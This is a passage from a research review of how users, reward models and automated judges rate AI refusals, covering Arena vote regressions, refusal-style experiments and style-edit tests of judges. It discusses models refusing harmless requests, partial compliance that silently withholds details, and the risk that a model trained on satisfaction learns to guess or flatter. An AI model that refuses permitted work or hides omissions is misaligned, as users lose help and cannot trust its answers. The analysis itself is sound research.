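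But according to the paper, the training procedure separates the prompt from the final reply before computing the features. The plots and the reward model may therefore be based on different measures of similarity, in which case there is no conflict to explain. The near-identical plots would then be poor evidence that similarity is unimportant in HH-RLHF.

Similarity may not explain all of the improvement from 72% to 77%. If the researchers used all 8,550 test pairs, the improvement is too large to be chance variation in which pairs ended up in the test set. But every added feature helped, even the refusal marker, whose rate was almost the same in both groups. Some of the gain could therefore come from the additional weights that the reward model can adjust, or from differences between training runs. A version trained with shuffled similarity scores would show how much of the gain depends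 on similarity, but the published comparison does not include one.

### What a test of restatement would need

None of these studies varies how much a response restates the prompt while keeping the rest of its content fixed, so they do not test whether restating the prompt makes a response more likely to win.

In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method but measured a different kind of similarity. They asked nine language models to choose between a human-written summary and a model-written one. The human summaries were between 95 and 105 words, the model summaries were requested at about 100 words, and each pair was shown in both orders. Most of the judges chose the model's summary more often when it shared fewer words with the human one. Because this overlap is between the two summaries, the result does not show whether judges prefer responses that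 repeat the prompt.

An experimenter could test whether naming the request helps a refusal win by comparing "I can't forge a doctor's note for you" with "I can't forge that particular document for you". The two refusals have the same length, make the same decision and give the same hint of a reason, but only the first names the doctor's note. By the word-count method, its similarity to the prompt is 0.41, compared with 0.10 for the second. If the refusal that names the request won more often over many such pairs, naming the request would be a likely cause.

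Echoing the prompt should be tested separately. The experimenter could add "You asked for a doctor's note" to one copy of a refusal and "Thank you for your message today" to another. Both sentences have six words and neither helps the user, but only the first repeats the request. A third copy with no added sentence would show whether the echo gains votes or is merely less annoying than the thanks. If the echo won, there would still be some doubt about why, because repeating a request also shows that the model understood it. Readers might value this more after a long or ambiguous prompt, so the experiment should include short, clear prompts as well as long or ambiguous ones.

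## Refusals in Chatbot Arena votes

In some Arena votes one of the two models refuses, and in a few both do. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, sorted nearly 100,000 responses from these votes by whether they refused and why. Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, compared with 36% for ordinary answers. Among ethical refusals, longer ones and those closer to the prompt won more often. This is the most direct evidence from real votes on how length matters among refusals, but the paper does not define the unit of its length estimate, which makes the estimate easy to misread.

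### Finding the refusals

Pasch started with 57,477 Arena comparisons and kept the 49,938 in which the user wrote only one prompt, so that each vote was a reaction to a single response from each model. Refusals are rare, and a random sample would have contained few of them, so he searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model". This turned up about 6,700 comparisons, and he hand-labeled the 3,500 responses in 1,750 of them.

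The labels were normal response, ethical refusal, technical refusal, ethical disclaimer and technical disclaimer. A response that gave both ethical and technical reasons counted as ethical. A response that declined the task counted as a refusal even if it included an explanation or suggested an alternative, so both refusals of the doctor's note would be ethical refusals.

As a check, GPT-4-turbo labeled the same responses. Cohen's kappa between its labels and the human labels was 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pasch reviewed a sample of 50 disagreements and judged the human label correct in 49.

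He then trained RoBERTa, a small language model suited to classifying text, on most of the labeled responses. It matched the human label for 88% of the responses held back for testing, compared with 80% for the best of the simpler methods, which used only word frequencies. RoBERTa received the response and the first 200 characters of the prompt, which is usually enough to tell why a model refused. If a model refused a long prompt without giving a reason, the reason may be in the part of the prompt that RoBERTa did not receive.

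The 88% accuracy figure comes from responses that Pasch had selected for their suspicious phrases. Only 41% of these were normal, compared with 87% in the full dataset. If RoBERTa mistook one in a hundred of the full dataset's 87,000 normal responses for an ethical refusal, about 870 of the 2,655 responses it labelled ethical refusals would be ordinary answers. The real number is probably far lower, because most answers look nothing like a refusal, but an overall accuracy figure cannot rule out such errors.

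### The refusal penalty

| Response type | Responses | Win | Loss | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Excluding ties, normal responses won 52% of their comparisons, technical refusals ("I can't") won 26%, and ethical refusals ("I shouldn't") won 14%.

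These averages depend on how the other model responded. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against normal responses, so their wins came disproportionately from comparisons with other refusals and disclaimers. Ethical disclaimers also gained from such comparisons. They won 38% of the time overall, slightly more than normal responses did, but only 27% of the time against normal responses.

Pasch therefore used linear regression to estimate the refusal penalty, the fall in win rate that goes with refusing instead of answering. The regression controls for the type of the other response, the length and prompt similarity of both responses, and which models wrote them. He estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points (standard error 1.1) and a technical refusal by 21.4 points (1.1).

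A win rate of 36% cannot fall by 37.5 points. The regression can produce this estimate because a linear model does not keep its predictions between 0% and 100%. The estimate also holds the other features constant, so it does not describe the average response. It compares a refusal with an answer of equal length, although most answers are longer. The 4% win rate against normal responses is easier to interpret, and it could hardly be lower.

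The penalty also depends on whether the regression accounts for which model refused. A companion study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), ran a similar regression on the same votes without terms for the responding model and found an ethical penalty of 32.2 points instead of 37.5. The difference suggests that the models that refused most were otherwise strong, and that their popularity hid part of the penalty when the regression left out those terms. Including the terms reduced the weight on length from 10.8 points to 7.9, probably because stronger models also wrote longer responses.

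The main table gives a tie coefficient of 0.005 for ethical refusals, which is almost certainly a misprint for 0.055, the value in the appendix. Every comparison ends in a win, a loss or a tie, so a feature that makes wins less likely must make losses and ties more likely by the same total amount. When the three regressions use the same data and features, the three coefficients for each feature must therefore sum to zero, apart from rounding. The coefficients for ethical refusals are −0.375 for wins and 0.320 for losses, so the sum is zero with 0.055 but −0.050 with 0.005. The main table also marks 0.005 as highly significant, although it is much smaller than its standard error of 0.014. The misprint does not affect the refusal penalty.

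### Length and similarity among refusals

To study wording, Pasch ran separate regressions on the ethical and the technical refusals. Both regressions again include the models and the type of response the opponent gave. The table shows the change in win rate, in percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation increase, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Feature | Ethical refusals | Technical refusals |
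|---|---|---|
| Length | +9.0 (2.9) | +2.6 (3.0) |
| Prompt similarity | +1.6 (0.6) | +2.5 (0.6) |

One more standard deviation of length would raise an ethical refusal's win rate by nine points, from 8% to 17%, which is roughly double but still less than half the win rate of a normal response. About six of the nine points come from fewer losses and three from fewer ties. One more standard deviation of similarity to the prompt would bring the win rate to just under 10%. If the gain from length continued at the same rate, it would take more than four standard deviations of extra length to offset the 37.5-point penalty for refusing.

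Pasch concludes that length helps ethical refusals but not technical ones, because only the estimate for ethical refusals is statistically significant. But the two estimates differ by 6.4 points, with a standard error of about 4.2 assuming the two groups are independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Length may matter equally for both kinds of refusal, and the data are also compatible with no effect on technical refusals.

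The weight on similarity among refusals is small but more consistent, and it is larger than the weight among all responses, which was only 0.6 points in the main regression, compared with 7.9 for length. In the PRISM ratings, by contrast, similarity had about two thirds the weight of length. Some of that weight may reflect vaguely worded refusals that the PRISM phrase count missed, and RoBERTa should detect more of these. But the difference could have other causes, because PRISM also had different raters and models and a finer rating scale.

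### How long is one unit?

The nine-point gain is hard to use without knowing how much extra text it refers to. Pasch standardized the character counts but does not say how many characters make one standard deviation, or whether he calculated it from all responses or only from refusals. A couple of extra sentences could double an ethical refusal's win rate if one standard deviation is 200 characters, but the same gain would take about 180 more words if it is 1,000.

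The published standard errors offer a clue. For a feature that overlaps little with the others,

standard error ≈ s / (√n × spread)

where n is the number of responses, s is the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the regression leaves unexplained, and "spread" is the standard deviation of the feature in this sample. For wins among the 2,655 ethical refusals, s is about 0.26. A feature with a spread of one unit should therefore have a standard error of about 0.5 points. The standard errors for prompt similarity and for the opponent's length are both 0.6, close to that value. The standard error for the refusal's own length is 2.9, which implies a spread of only about 0.17 units.

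We would expect this if Pasch standardized length over all responses. Refusals are mostly short, so their lengths differ much less than those of a one-line reply and an essay. The calculation is rough, because a few very long refusals, or models that each write refusals of a characteristic length, would also raise the standard error. Still, if the spread is anywhere near 0.17, a typical difference in length between two ethical refusals corresponds to about 1.5 points rather than 9, which is similar to the figure for prompt similarity. Length would then appear to dominate in the table mostly because of the choice of unit.

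The two refusals of the doctor's note differ in length by 189 characters. If the unit of length is 1,000 characters, that difference corresponds to 1.7 points, which would raise an 8% win rate to just under 10%. If the unit is 200 characters, it corresponds to 8.5 points. The standard errors are more consistent with an effect near the smaller figure, but Pasch would need to publish the size of the unit to settle the question.

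### What else could make longer refusals win

Pasch advises developers to "Provide context, reasoning, or alternatives" when refusing. This advice is sensible, but his regressions do not test it because he did not record whether a refusal contained an explanation or an alternative, a limitation he acknowledges. The gain from length could come from explanations, offers of other help, politeness or padding.

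Some of the longest refusals may also contain substantial help. For example, a model might decline to forge a doctor's note but write an honest email to the user's employer instead. The labeling rules still count this as a refusal because the model did not do what the user asked. If voters prefer it to a one-sentence apology, they may just be rewarding the email.

Labeling errors could produce a similar pattern. The 2,655 ethical refusals won only about 210 comparisons, so the length estimate rests on few wins. If 5% of them were ordinary answers and won at the usual 36%, those 133 responses would account for about 48 wins, nearly a quarter of the total. Because answers tend to be longer than refusals, even a small number of mislabeled answers could make length appear to help refusals win even if it doesn't. Reading the longest few hundred "ethical refusals" by hand would be a quick way to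 check.

The prompt may also affect how people vote. A model might give a long, careful refusal when a user asks about weapons and a curt one when a user asks for a rude joke. If voters find the first refusal more justified, they will choose it more often whatever its length. The regression adjusts for the models but not for the content of the prompt, so it cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the prompt.

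More fundamentally, the regression estimates one length effect for all opponents. An ethical refusal of any length has little chance against an answer, but length could matter much more against another refusal. To learn whether a longer refusal beats a shorter one, we would want a separate estimate for comparisons in which both models refused, which Pasch does not report. The regression's 2,655 rows match the total number of ethical refusals, so those comparisons also appear to enter it twice, once from each side. Treating the two rows as separate evidence may make the standard errors too small.

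### Does the prompt justify the refusal?

Pasch also examined whether voters accept a refusal more readily when the request is plainly harmful. He ran the prompts that had led to ethical refusals through OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that flags categories such as hate, violence and illegal activity. It flagged 796 prompts and left 1,859 (70%) unflagged. Many unflagged prompts were ambiguous or trivial requests, such as jokes or ways to cheat in video games.

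| Prompt | Win | Loss | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 11% | 43% | 45% |
| Not flagged | 7% | 55% | 38% |

The four-point difference in win rate is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Pasch takes it as a sign that voters find refusals more acceptable when the request is clearly inappropriate, and he argues that models should avoid refusing harmless requests. His interpretation may be right, but the table does not account for the other model's response. A flagged prompt is more likely to make both models refuse, and a refusal does better against another refusal than against an answer.

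This alone could explain the gap. If ethical refusals won 4% of votes against normal responses and 16% against everything else, whatever the prompt, they would win 11% overall when 58% of their opponents gave something other than a normal response, and 7% when only 25% did. The higher tie rate for flagged prompts fits this explanation, since voters presumably call a tie more often when neither model helps. Comparing only votes in which the opponent answered normally would show whether voters are more forgiving of refusals when the prompt is flagged.

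The results for individual categories are less reliable. Refusals won 15% of the time on prompts flagged as illicit and 17% on those flagged as hate, but there were only 41 hate prompts, so 17% is about seven wins. The table also gives identical win, loss and tie rates for "sexual" (42 prompts) and "violence" (234 prompts). The two "illicit" categories (443 and 199 prompts) also match each other on all three rates. These matches suggest a copying error, so the 5% win rate for violence is not very reliable.

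### Two automated judges on the same comparisons

In the companion study, Pasch gave the same comparisons to two automated judges, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B, and asked each to pick the better response or declare a tie. Both chose ethical refusals far more often than people did.

| Response type | Outcome | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | Win | 8% | 31% | 27% |
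| | Loss | 51% | 50% | 58% |
| | Tie | 41% | 19% | 15% |
| Technical refusal | Win | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| | Loss | 46% | 59% | 66% |
| | Tie | 39% | 14% | 9% |

Pasch calls this a "moderation bias". He suggests that training models to value safe behavior leads them to reward it when they judge other models' responses. His data are consistent with that explanation, though he did not test how training affects the judges.

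Part of the gap exists simply because both judges declared far fewer ties than people did. For ethical refusals, GPT-4o declared 22 percentage points fewer. If those ties had split evenly between wins and losses, ethical refusals would have won 19% and lost 62%. They actually won 31% and lost 50%, which leaves about 12 of the 23 extra points unexplained. The same calculation for Llama leaves about 6 points. The even split is an assumption, but it works well for technical refusals under GPT-4o, where it predicts a win rate of 28% or 29% and the actual rate is 27%.

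GPT-4o seems to penalize ethical refusals less than people do, but not refusals in general. Llama penalizes ethical refusals slightly less than people do and technical refusals more. The regressions show the same pattern, with a penalty for ethical refusals of 32 points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. The penalty for technical refusals was 20 points with both users and GPT-4o and 29 with Llama.

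The judges also weighed style differently. Across all responses, one standard deviation of extra length added 10.8 points to the win rate with users, 5.8 with GPT-4o and 13.5 with Llama. The same increase in similarity to the prompt added only 0.4 points with users but 3.3 with GPT-4o and 3.8 with Llama. A developer who replaced voters with GPT-4o would reduce the advantage of long responses but increase the advantage of responses similar to the prompt. These regressions leave out the strength of the responding model, so some of the differences may reflect which models each judge preferred. They also cover every kind of response, so we cannot tell whether either judge favors the longer of two refusals.

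### Moderation policies and the choice of model

People also choose which requests to make and which model to use, and refusals can affect both choices. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) studies these choices with votes from LMArena. It estimates a discrete choice model, a statistical model that uses the options people pick to infer how much they value different features. The Bradley-Terry formula is a simple example. The paper's version also covers people's preference for making risky prompts, which a language model might refuse.

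They find that proprietary models give better responses and hold larger market shares than open-source models, but also refuse more. This supports the explanation above for why the refusal penalty grew when Pasch accounted for the responding model. In their analysis, strict moderation by the strongest models lets weaker open-source models compete on risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, the proprietary models' market share could grow even larger.

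These results concern how often models refuse, not how they word a refusal, but they illustrate that a model's win rate depends on the prompts people submit. Frequent refusals lower the win rate only a little on a site where nearly everyone asks for recipes and code, and much more on one where many people test the model's limits.

### Chat logs and newer refusals

A vote shows which response someone prefers, but not what they do after a refusal. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used logs from two public chat services to study whether people sent another message after a model refused their first request. Because models generate text with some randomness, the same model will sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. Comparing these cases comes closer to an experiment than simply comparing refused prompts with answered ones.

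In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, the share of people who continued clearly dropped, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. For one version of GPT-4-Turbo, Kireyev divided the refusals at their median length. Short refusals reduced the share who continued by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. The difference is in the same direction as in the Arena votes, but the short and long refusals may have answered different kinds of prompts, and Kireyev uses the split only to check that both kinds reduce the share who continue.

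People sometimes continue a conversation without being satisfied with it. In one dataset, people appeared more likely to continue after a refusal from GPT-3.5-turbo, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference. Among those who wrote something after a refusal, 78% repeated or escalated the request. Short refusals, with a median length of 62 characters, accounted for the whole apparent increase, and many people seem to have treated them as an invitation to try again.

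Kireyev notes that Pasch makes no causal adjustment, an objection that is weaker for the refusal penalty than for the effect of length. In the chat logs, people who made risky requests were less likely to continue whatever the response, which inflated the estimated effect of refusing. For the model Koala-13b, adjustment reduced that estimate from 21 points to 3. In an Arena vote, both models respond to the same prompt, so this problem mostly disappears when one refuses and the other answers. It remains in the length estimate, which compares long refusals of some prompts with short refusals of others.

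Feedback within conversations shows less of a penalty for refusals than Arena votes do. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined messages in which people praised or criticized a response. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in one dataset and under 1% in the other, and the rate was about the same whether the feedback was positive or negative. Oprea and Bâra also found almost no difference in refusals between chosen and rejected responses in HH-RLHF, although their refusal count was implausibly high. Arena voters may penalize refusals more because they can often see that another model answered.

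The Arena votes are also old. Pasch first published his analysis in January 2025, and refusals have changed since. Li and colleagues found that 92% of GPT-4o's refusals were bare, as were 68% and 77% of those from two versions of Llama 3.1. Most of the newer models they tested usually gave ethical reasons, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 92% of its refusals. Length is a fair sign that a refusal includes an explanation when most refusals are one-line templates, but once nearly all of them include one, extra length may reflect repetition or lecturing instead.

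Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis on newer votes. A replication could start with the 140,000 conversations that LMArena released in July 2025. It could count length in words, record explanations and alternatives separately, and report the comparisons between two refusals on their own.

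## Experiments in which people rate different kinds of refusal

Pasch's analysis of Arena votes could not separate the effect of a longer refusal from the effect of the prompt that led to it. An experimenter can avoid this problem by writing several refusals of the same request and choosing which one each person reads. Differences in the ratings then come from the refusals, though not necessarily from the feature the experimenter meant to test.

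*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one on technical limitations and one on refusals due to a provider's social policies. The experiments compared a brief, unexplained denial with factual, opinionated and diverting denials. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style.

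### Five responses to the same question

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, adapted three strategies from that work and added two of their own:

- A direct refusal declines concisely, as in "I can't answer that."
- An explanation-based refusal declines and gives a reason.
- A redirection declines and offers related information.
- Partial compliance discusses the topic in general terms but leaves out specific, usable details, without saying so.
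- Full compliance answers the question.

GPT-4o wrote all five responses to each of 20 questions. The questions, such as "What are some effective ways to create fire without matches?", look harmless. The experiment varied the motivation that participants had to imagine for asking. For the fire question, the benign motivation was preparing for a camping trip, and the malicious one was planning a crime and possibly needing to burn the evidence.

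Each of the 480 participants used four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. Participants made one benign and one malicious request to each chatbot. The chatbot fully answered one request and gave one of four limited responses to the other. For some participants the chatbots always fully answered the benign request, and for the rest they always fully answered the malicious one. Each participant saw every limited response once, and the pairing of limited responses with topics rotated between participants. The experiment therefore produced 3,840 evaluations, 1,920 of full compliance and 480 of each limited response.

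Participants rated each response on several 7-point scales immediately after reading it. Unlike Arena voters, they never chose between two responses.

### How people rated each strategy

Zheng and colleagues report how far each strategy's ratings differed from those for full compliance. Adding these differences to the full compliance scores gives the averages below. Lower frustration scores are better.

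| Strategy | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Explanation-based refusal | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

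According to the paper, partial compliance reduced negative perceptions by more than 50% compared with direct refusal, measured by how far ratings fell below those for full compliance. Satisfaction was 3.45 points lower for direct refusal than for full compliance and 1.41 points lower for partial compliance, a 59% smaller drop. The frustration rating itself was about a third lower for partial compliance (3.41) than for direct refusal (5.15).

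A partially compliant response also never declines the task, so it is not a refusal in the usual sense. Pasch's classifier would probably have labeled many such responses as normal answers. Satisfaction with the three strategies that openly decline ranged only from 2.07 to 2.84, so much of partial compliance's advantage may come from not looking like a refusal.

The transparency ratings support this reading. Participants rated partial compliance slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, although GPT-4o was told to be vague and not to mention any limitation. They could only judge how open the response seemed, since they did not know what it had left out.

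The ratings cover only 100 texts, from 20 questions and five strategies. The regressions treat the ratings as independent, even though each person gave eight sets of ratings and many people rated the same text. The large differences in the table would almost certainly remain in a stricter analysis. The difference of 0.06 in satisfaction between explanations and redirections is too small to interpret.

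### Malicious motivations

Participants preferred full compliance even when imagining a malicious purpose. Zheng and colleagues also report that people with malicious motivations reacted more negatively to refusals than people with benign motivations, but their coefficients for satisfaction do not support this.

The problem is in the regression, which has terms for strategy, motivation, the combination of the two, and "guardrail alignment". A guardrail is aligned if the chatbot fully answers a benign request or does not fully answer a malicious one. In this design, strategy and motivation completely determine alignment. For example, if a participant received a direct refusal of a malicious request, the guardrail must have been aligned. Many different sets of coefficients therefore fit the data equally well, and the coefficient for a combination such as "direct refusal and malicious" cannot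 be interpreted by itself.

The sum of the coefficients for each combination is still meaningful, because it is the same in every set. Compared with a full answer to a benign request, satisfaction with a direct refusal of a benign request was 3.94 points lower (−3.14 − 0.80). For a malicious request it was only 3.28 points lower (−3.14 + 0.47 − 0.61). The same arithmetic for all ten combinations gives these satisfaction scores:

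| Strategy | Benign motivation | Malicious motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Explanation-based refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Participants with malicious motivations were, if anything, less dissatisfied with an open refusal than those whose benign requests were refused, perhaps because they had expected to be refused. The two groups were also different people. Some participants in the benign group had just watched the same chatbot answer a malicious request, which may have made the refusal more annoying.

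Participants clearly preferred full compliance in both columns, which is less alarming because a malicious request can have a harmless answer. In the malicious version of "How do vaccines work?", the participant is writing a speech against vaccination, but a full answer is still an accurate account of vaccines. The researchers had also screened every response for harmful content. On average, participants rated full answers to malicious requests at about 5.8 out of 7 for ethical appropriateness, which is reasonable if the answers contained nothing dangerous. They might have judged a working recipe for a poison differently.

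The participants were also only playing a role, such as someone committing fraud, so they lost nothing when the chatbot refused. Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that the participants kept to the role.

### Did the strategies also differ in length?

The responses almost certainly differed in length across strategies, because GPT-4o was instructed to write concise direct refusals and comprehensive full answers, with no target length for any strategy. The published regressions do not control for length, so it may explain some of the differences in ratings. Length may also have affected Wester and colleagues' result, since their least popular style was brief by design.

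Adding length to the regression would not fully solve the problem, because length is a mediator between the reason and the rating. It would be better to compare the explained refusal with one that gives no reason but is padded to the same length.

Even a word count of the 100 texts would help show whether length affected the ratings. If the redirections were much longer than the explained refusals, their nearly equal satisfaction scores would be evidence against a general preference for longer text. If the partial compliance texts were several times longer than any of the open refusals, length could still explain some of their success.

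### What a reason adds

The comparison between direct and explanation-based refusals comes closest to isolating a reason. The explained version scored higher on every positive measure, but by very different amounts:

| Measure | Gain from explaining | Share of the gap to full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.60 | 16% |
| Satisfaction | 0.77 | 22% |
| Willingness to use again | 0.79 | 27% |
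| Ethical appropriateness | 0.91 | 39% |
| Transparency | 1.53 | 58% |

This pattern is plausible if the reasons themselves affected the ratings. An explanation tells the user why the chatbot refused, which should increase transparency most, but it does not provide what the user asked for. If people had simply rated longer text higher, the gains might have been more even, although longer text could also look more transparent. The gain in satisfaction was about the same for benign requests (0.78) as for malicious ones (0.74).

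In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the added text much shorter. Their 599 participants each read 18 questions with prepared responses, some correct and some false. None, two or four of the responses were refusals, depending on the group. The refusals were technical and read "I'm unable to answer that question" or "I am unable to answer that question". Half of the groups that saw refusals also saw a reason, either "as I found conflicting information" or "as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information".

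The added clause raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 on a 5-point scale when two of the 18 responses were refusals. That gain is 17% of the scale's range, compared with 13% for the 0.77-point gain on Zheng and colleagues' 7-point scale. When four of the responses were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The five-word and seven-word reasons did about equally well.

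The result for frequent refusals is evidence against the simplest kind of length bias. Both groups read the same extra words, so a fixed bonus for length should have produced the same gain in both. However, no group read a meaningless clause of the same length, so we cannot tell how much of the gain from rare explanations came from the reason and how much from a less abrupt sentence.

It is not obvious why the benefit shrank. Nahar and colleagues suggest that an explanation cannot compensate when a system repeatedly fails to answer. However, an explanation still helped in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, where half of the responses were not full answers. Each of Zheng and colleagues' participants saw only one explained refusal, while those in Nahar and colleagues' high-frequency group saw each stock reason twice. The reasons may have become less convincing with repetition. An experiment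 could test this by giving a different, specific reason each time.

Participants' overall evaluations did not differ clearly among a chatbot that explained its refusals, one that refused without explaining and one that never refused. Better wording can therefore make an individual refusal more acceptable without noticeably changing how people judge the chatbot.

### Features that a word count misses

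Here are three more ways to refuse to write the doctor's note, each 12 words long:

- "I can't write that because my guidelines don't allow forged medical notes."
- "I can't write that because lying to your employer would be wrong."
- "I can't write that, but I can help you email your employer."

A regression on length would treat these refusals as identical, though their content differs. The one that cites guidelines attributes the refusal to the provider's rules, while the one about lying criticizes what the user wants to do. The one that offers to help with an email gives no reason for refusing, but it offers the user an alternative.

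Li and colleagues recorded these features separately. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, the newest from early 2026, and the models refused in 77% of cases. GPT-5.5 then labeled the responses using a codebook the researchers developed by hand. The table shows how common each feature was among the refusals.

| Feature | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| Reason: harm or wrongness of the request | 70% |
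| Reason: none | 23% |
| Reason: the provider's policy | 6% |
| Reason: lack of ability | 1% |
| Offers other help or another topic | 55% |
| Carries out an alternative | 39% |

Each refusal has only one kind of reason in this scheme, but it can both offer an alternative and carry one out. GPT-5.5 matched the human label for the reason in 94% of the refusals in a validation set, so those labels are fairly reliable. Agreement on whether a refusal carried out an alternative was 83%, so the 39% figure is less certain.

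Blame was also common. Li and colleagues label a refusal "negative stance" when it explicitly presents the request or its purpose as wrong. About 40% of refusals to prompts about suicide and self-harm did this, the lowest rate among the five topic groups. They point out that clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude towards people who may harm themselves, and that a user in distress may already feel shame.

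Kind wording in a refusal can still imply blame. When a prompt asked how to paralyze someone with a knife, Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggested seeing a mental health professional if the user was having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues counted this as empathy but argue that it also implies something is wrong with the user. When users vote on responses, such a sentence would make the refusal longer and might also make them angrier.

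OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, compared with 0–4% for models from early 2026. But an apology does not necessarily make a refusal less judgmental. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, analyzed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tended to raise the stakes between chatbot and user despite their apologetic openings.

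Neither of these analyses tested how users react, and the experiments did not separate the kinds of reason. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o an example of an explained refusal in which the reason was that the information "could potentially enable harmful activities". A camper who asks how to light a fire might prefer a refusal that cites the provider's rules to one that implies the camper may be planning arson, but an appeal to policy may sound evasive. Researchers could test which people prefer by showing them refusals of equal length that differ only in where they place the responsibility.

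### Six reward models and the same five strategies

If people prefer some refusals to others, training could in principle teach models to write the preferred ones. To test whether it would, Zheng and colleagues scored the five strategies with five reward models and with GPT-4o as an automated judge. They used 45 questions of their own, including the 20 shown to participants, and 440 from CASE-Bench, a set of questions that look harmful but can be harmless in context. Each question appeared in three versions, one without a motivation, one with a benign motivation and one with a malicious one.

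The motivation affected most of these scorers' ratings much more than it affected people's. On the 45 harmless-looking questions, a malicious motivation shifted the highest scores from full and partial compliance to direct and explained refusals. On CASE-Bench, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the motivation, while the others ranked it lower.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward models undervalue partial compliance, which often ranked lowest of the four limited responses in both datasets. However, it was among the higher-ranked responses to harmless-looking questions with benign motivations. The clearest conflict with the participants' ratings is therefore over malicious requests, for which several models ranked direct refusal first.

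Several reward models ranked direct refusals first, even though these were meant to be the most concise responses, so a simple preference for longer text cannot explain that result. The test does not examine whether the models would score the longer of two refusals higher when both give the same reason.

The reward models' low scores for partial compliance may partly explain why chatbots rarely use it. Zheng and colleagues classified the responses of nine language models to the same questions and found that partial compliance was less common than the other limited responses. They did not train any model with these reward models, so the connection is untested.

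### Satisfaction is not a measure of safety

Whether the reward models are wrong depends on what a good refusal should achieve. Someone who says they need investment strategies to lure people into a fraud may be more satisfied with a vague response than a clear refusal, but their satisfaction is a poor reason to prefer the vague response. A clear refusal also tells an honest user that the chatbot has left something out, so they know to look elsewhere.

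People can also be more satisfied with a worse response. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, participants could partly tell false answers from correct ones, rating the false ones about 0.8 points less accurate. But they were about a point and a half more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. A chatbot trained on these satisfaction ratings could learn to guess instead of admitting that it does not know.

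For harmful requests, the comparable danger is a response that pleases the user by revealing too much. Zheng and colleagues' experiment could not detect this because its questions were harmless, and even full answers contained nothing dangerous for partial compliance to withhold. If someone asks how to make explosives, a general account of the chemistry might be useless to one person but give another the step they were missing. Testing for this danger would require harmful questions and specialists who could judge how much closer each response brings someone to causing harm. Ratings from the people who asked could then show how much less satisfied they are with safer responses.

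## Tests that change a response's style and ask a model to choose

Zheng and colleagues' direct refusals were both short and unexplained, so either feature could account for their low ratings. A controlled edit avoids this problem by changing only one feature of a response. The researcher then asks a model to choose between the original and the edited copy. If the copy is longer but contains nothing new, any preference for it is length bias.

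Researchers mostly run these tests on automated judges and reward models, which can compare thousands of pairs cheaply. Developers use the same kinds of models to evaluate and train chatbots, so knowing which responses these models rate higher is useful even when people prefer others.

It is hard to change only one feature of a response. A language model usually does the rewriting, and when it makes a text longer, it may also make it more detailed, more formal or worse. Studies of length disagree partly because their rewriters added different things to the responses.

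### Apologies and longer wording in safety judgments

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 automated judges which of two responses was safer, or whether both were equally safe. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts on misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse. The responses came from a range of models and formed 2,303 pairs.

Three of the edits added a fixed piece of text: an apology at the start, a reference to a made-up source or an offer of further help at the end. A fourth used Command R, a model from the AI company Cohere, to reword the response at greater length without changing its meaning. The fifth only swapped the order of the two responses.

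Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant put each edit through two tests:

- **Copy test:** The judge compared a response with an edited copy of itself. The edit was not supposed to affect safety, so the right verdict was a tie. The score is the share of comparisons that the copy won minus the share that it lost. A copy that wins 40%, loses 30% and ties 30% scores +10.
- **Two-model test:** The judge compared responses from two different models. The researchers then edited all of one model's responses and measured the change in its win rate, in percentage points.

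| Judge | Apology, copy test | Apology, two-model test | Longer wording, copy test | Longer wording, two-model test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −25 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −14 | −1 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | −9 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −12 | −1 |
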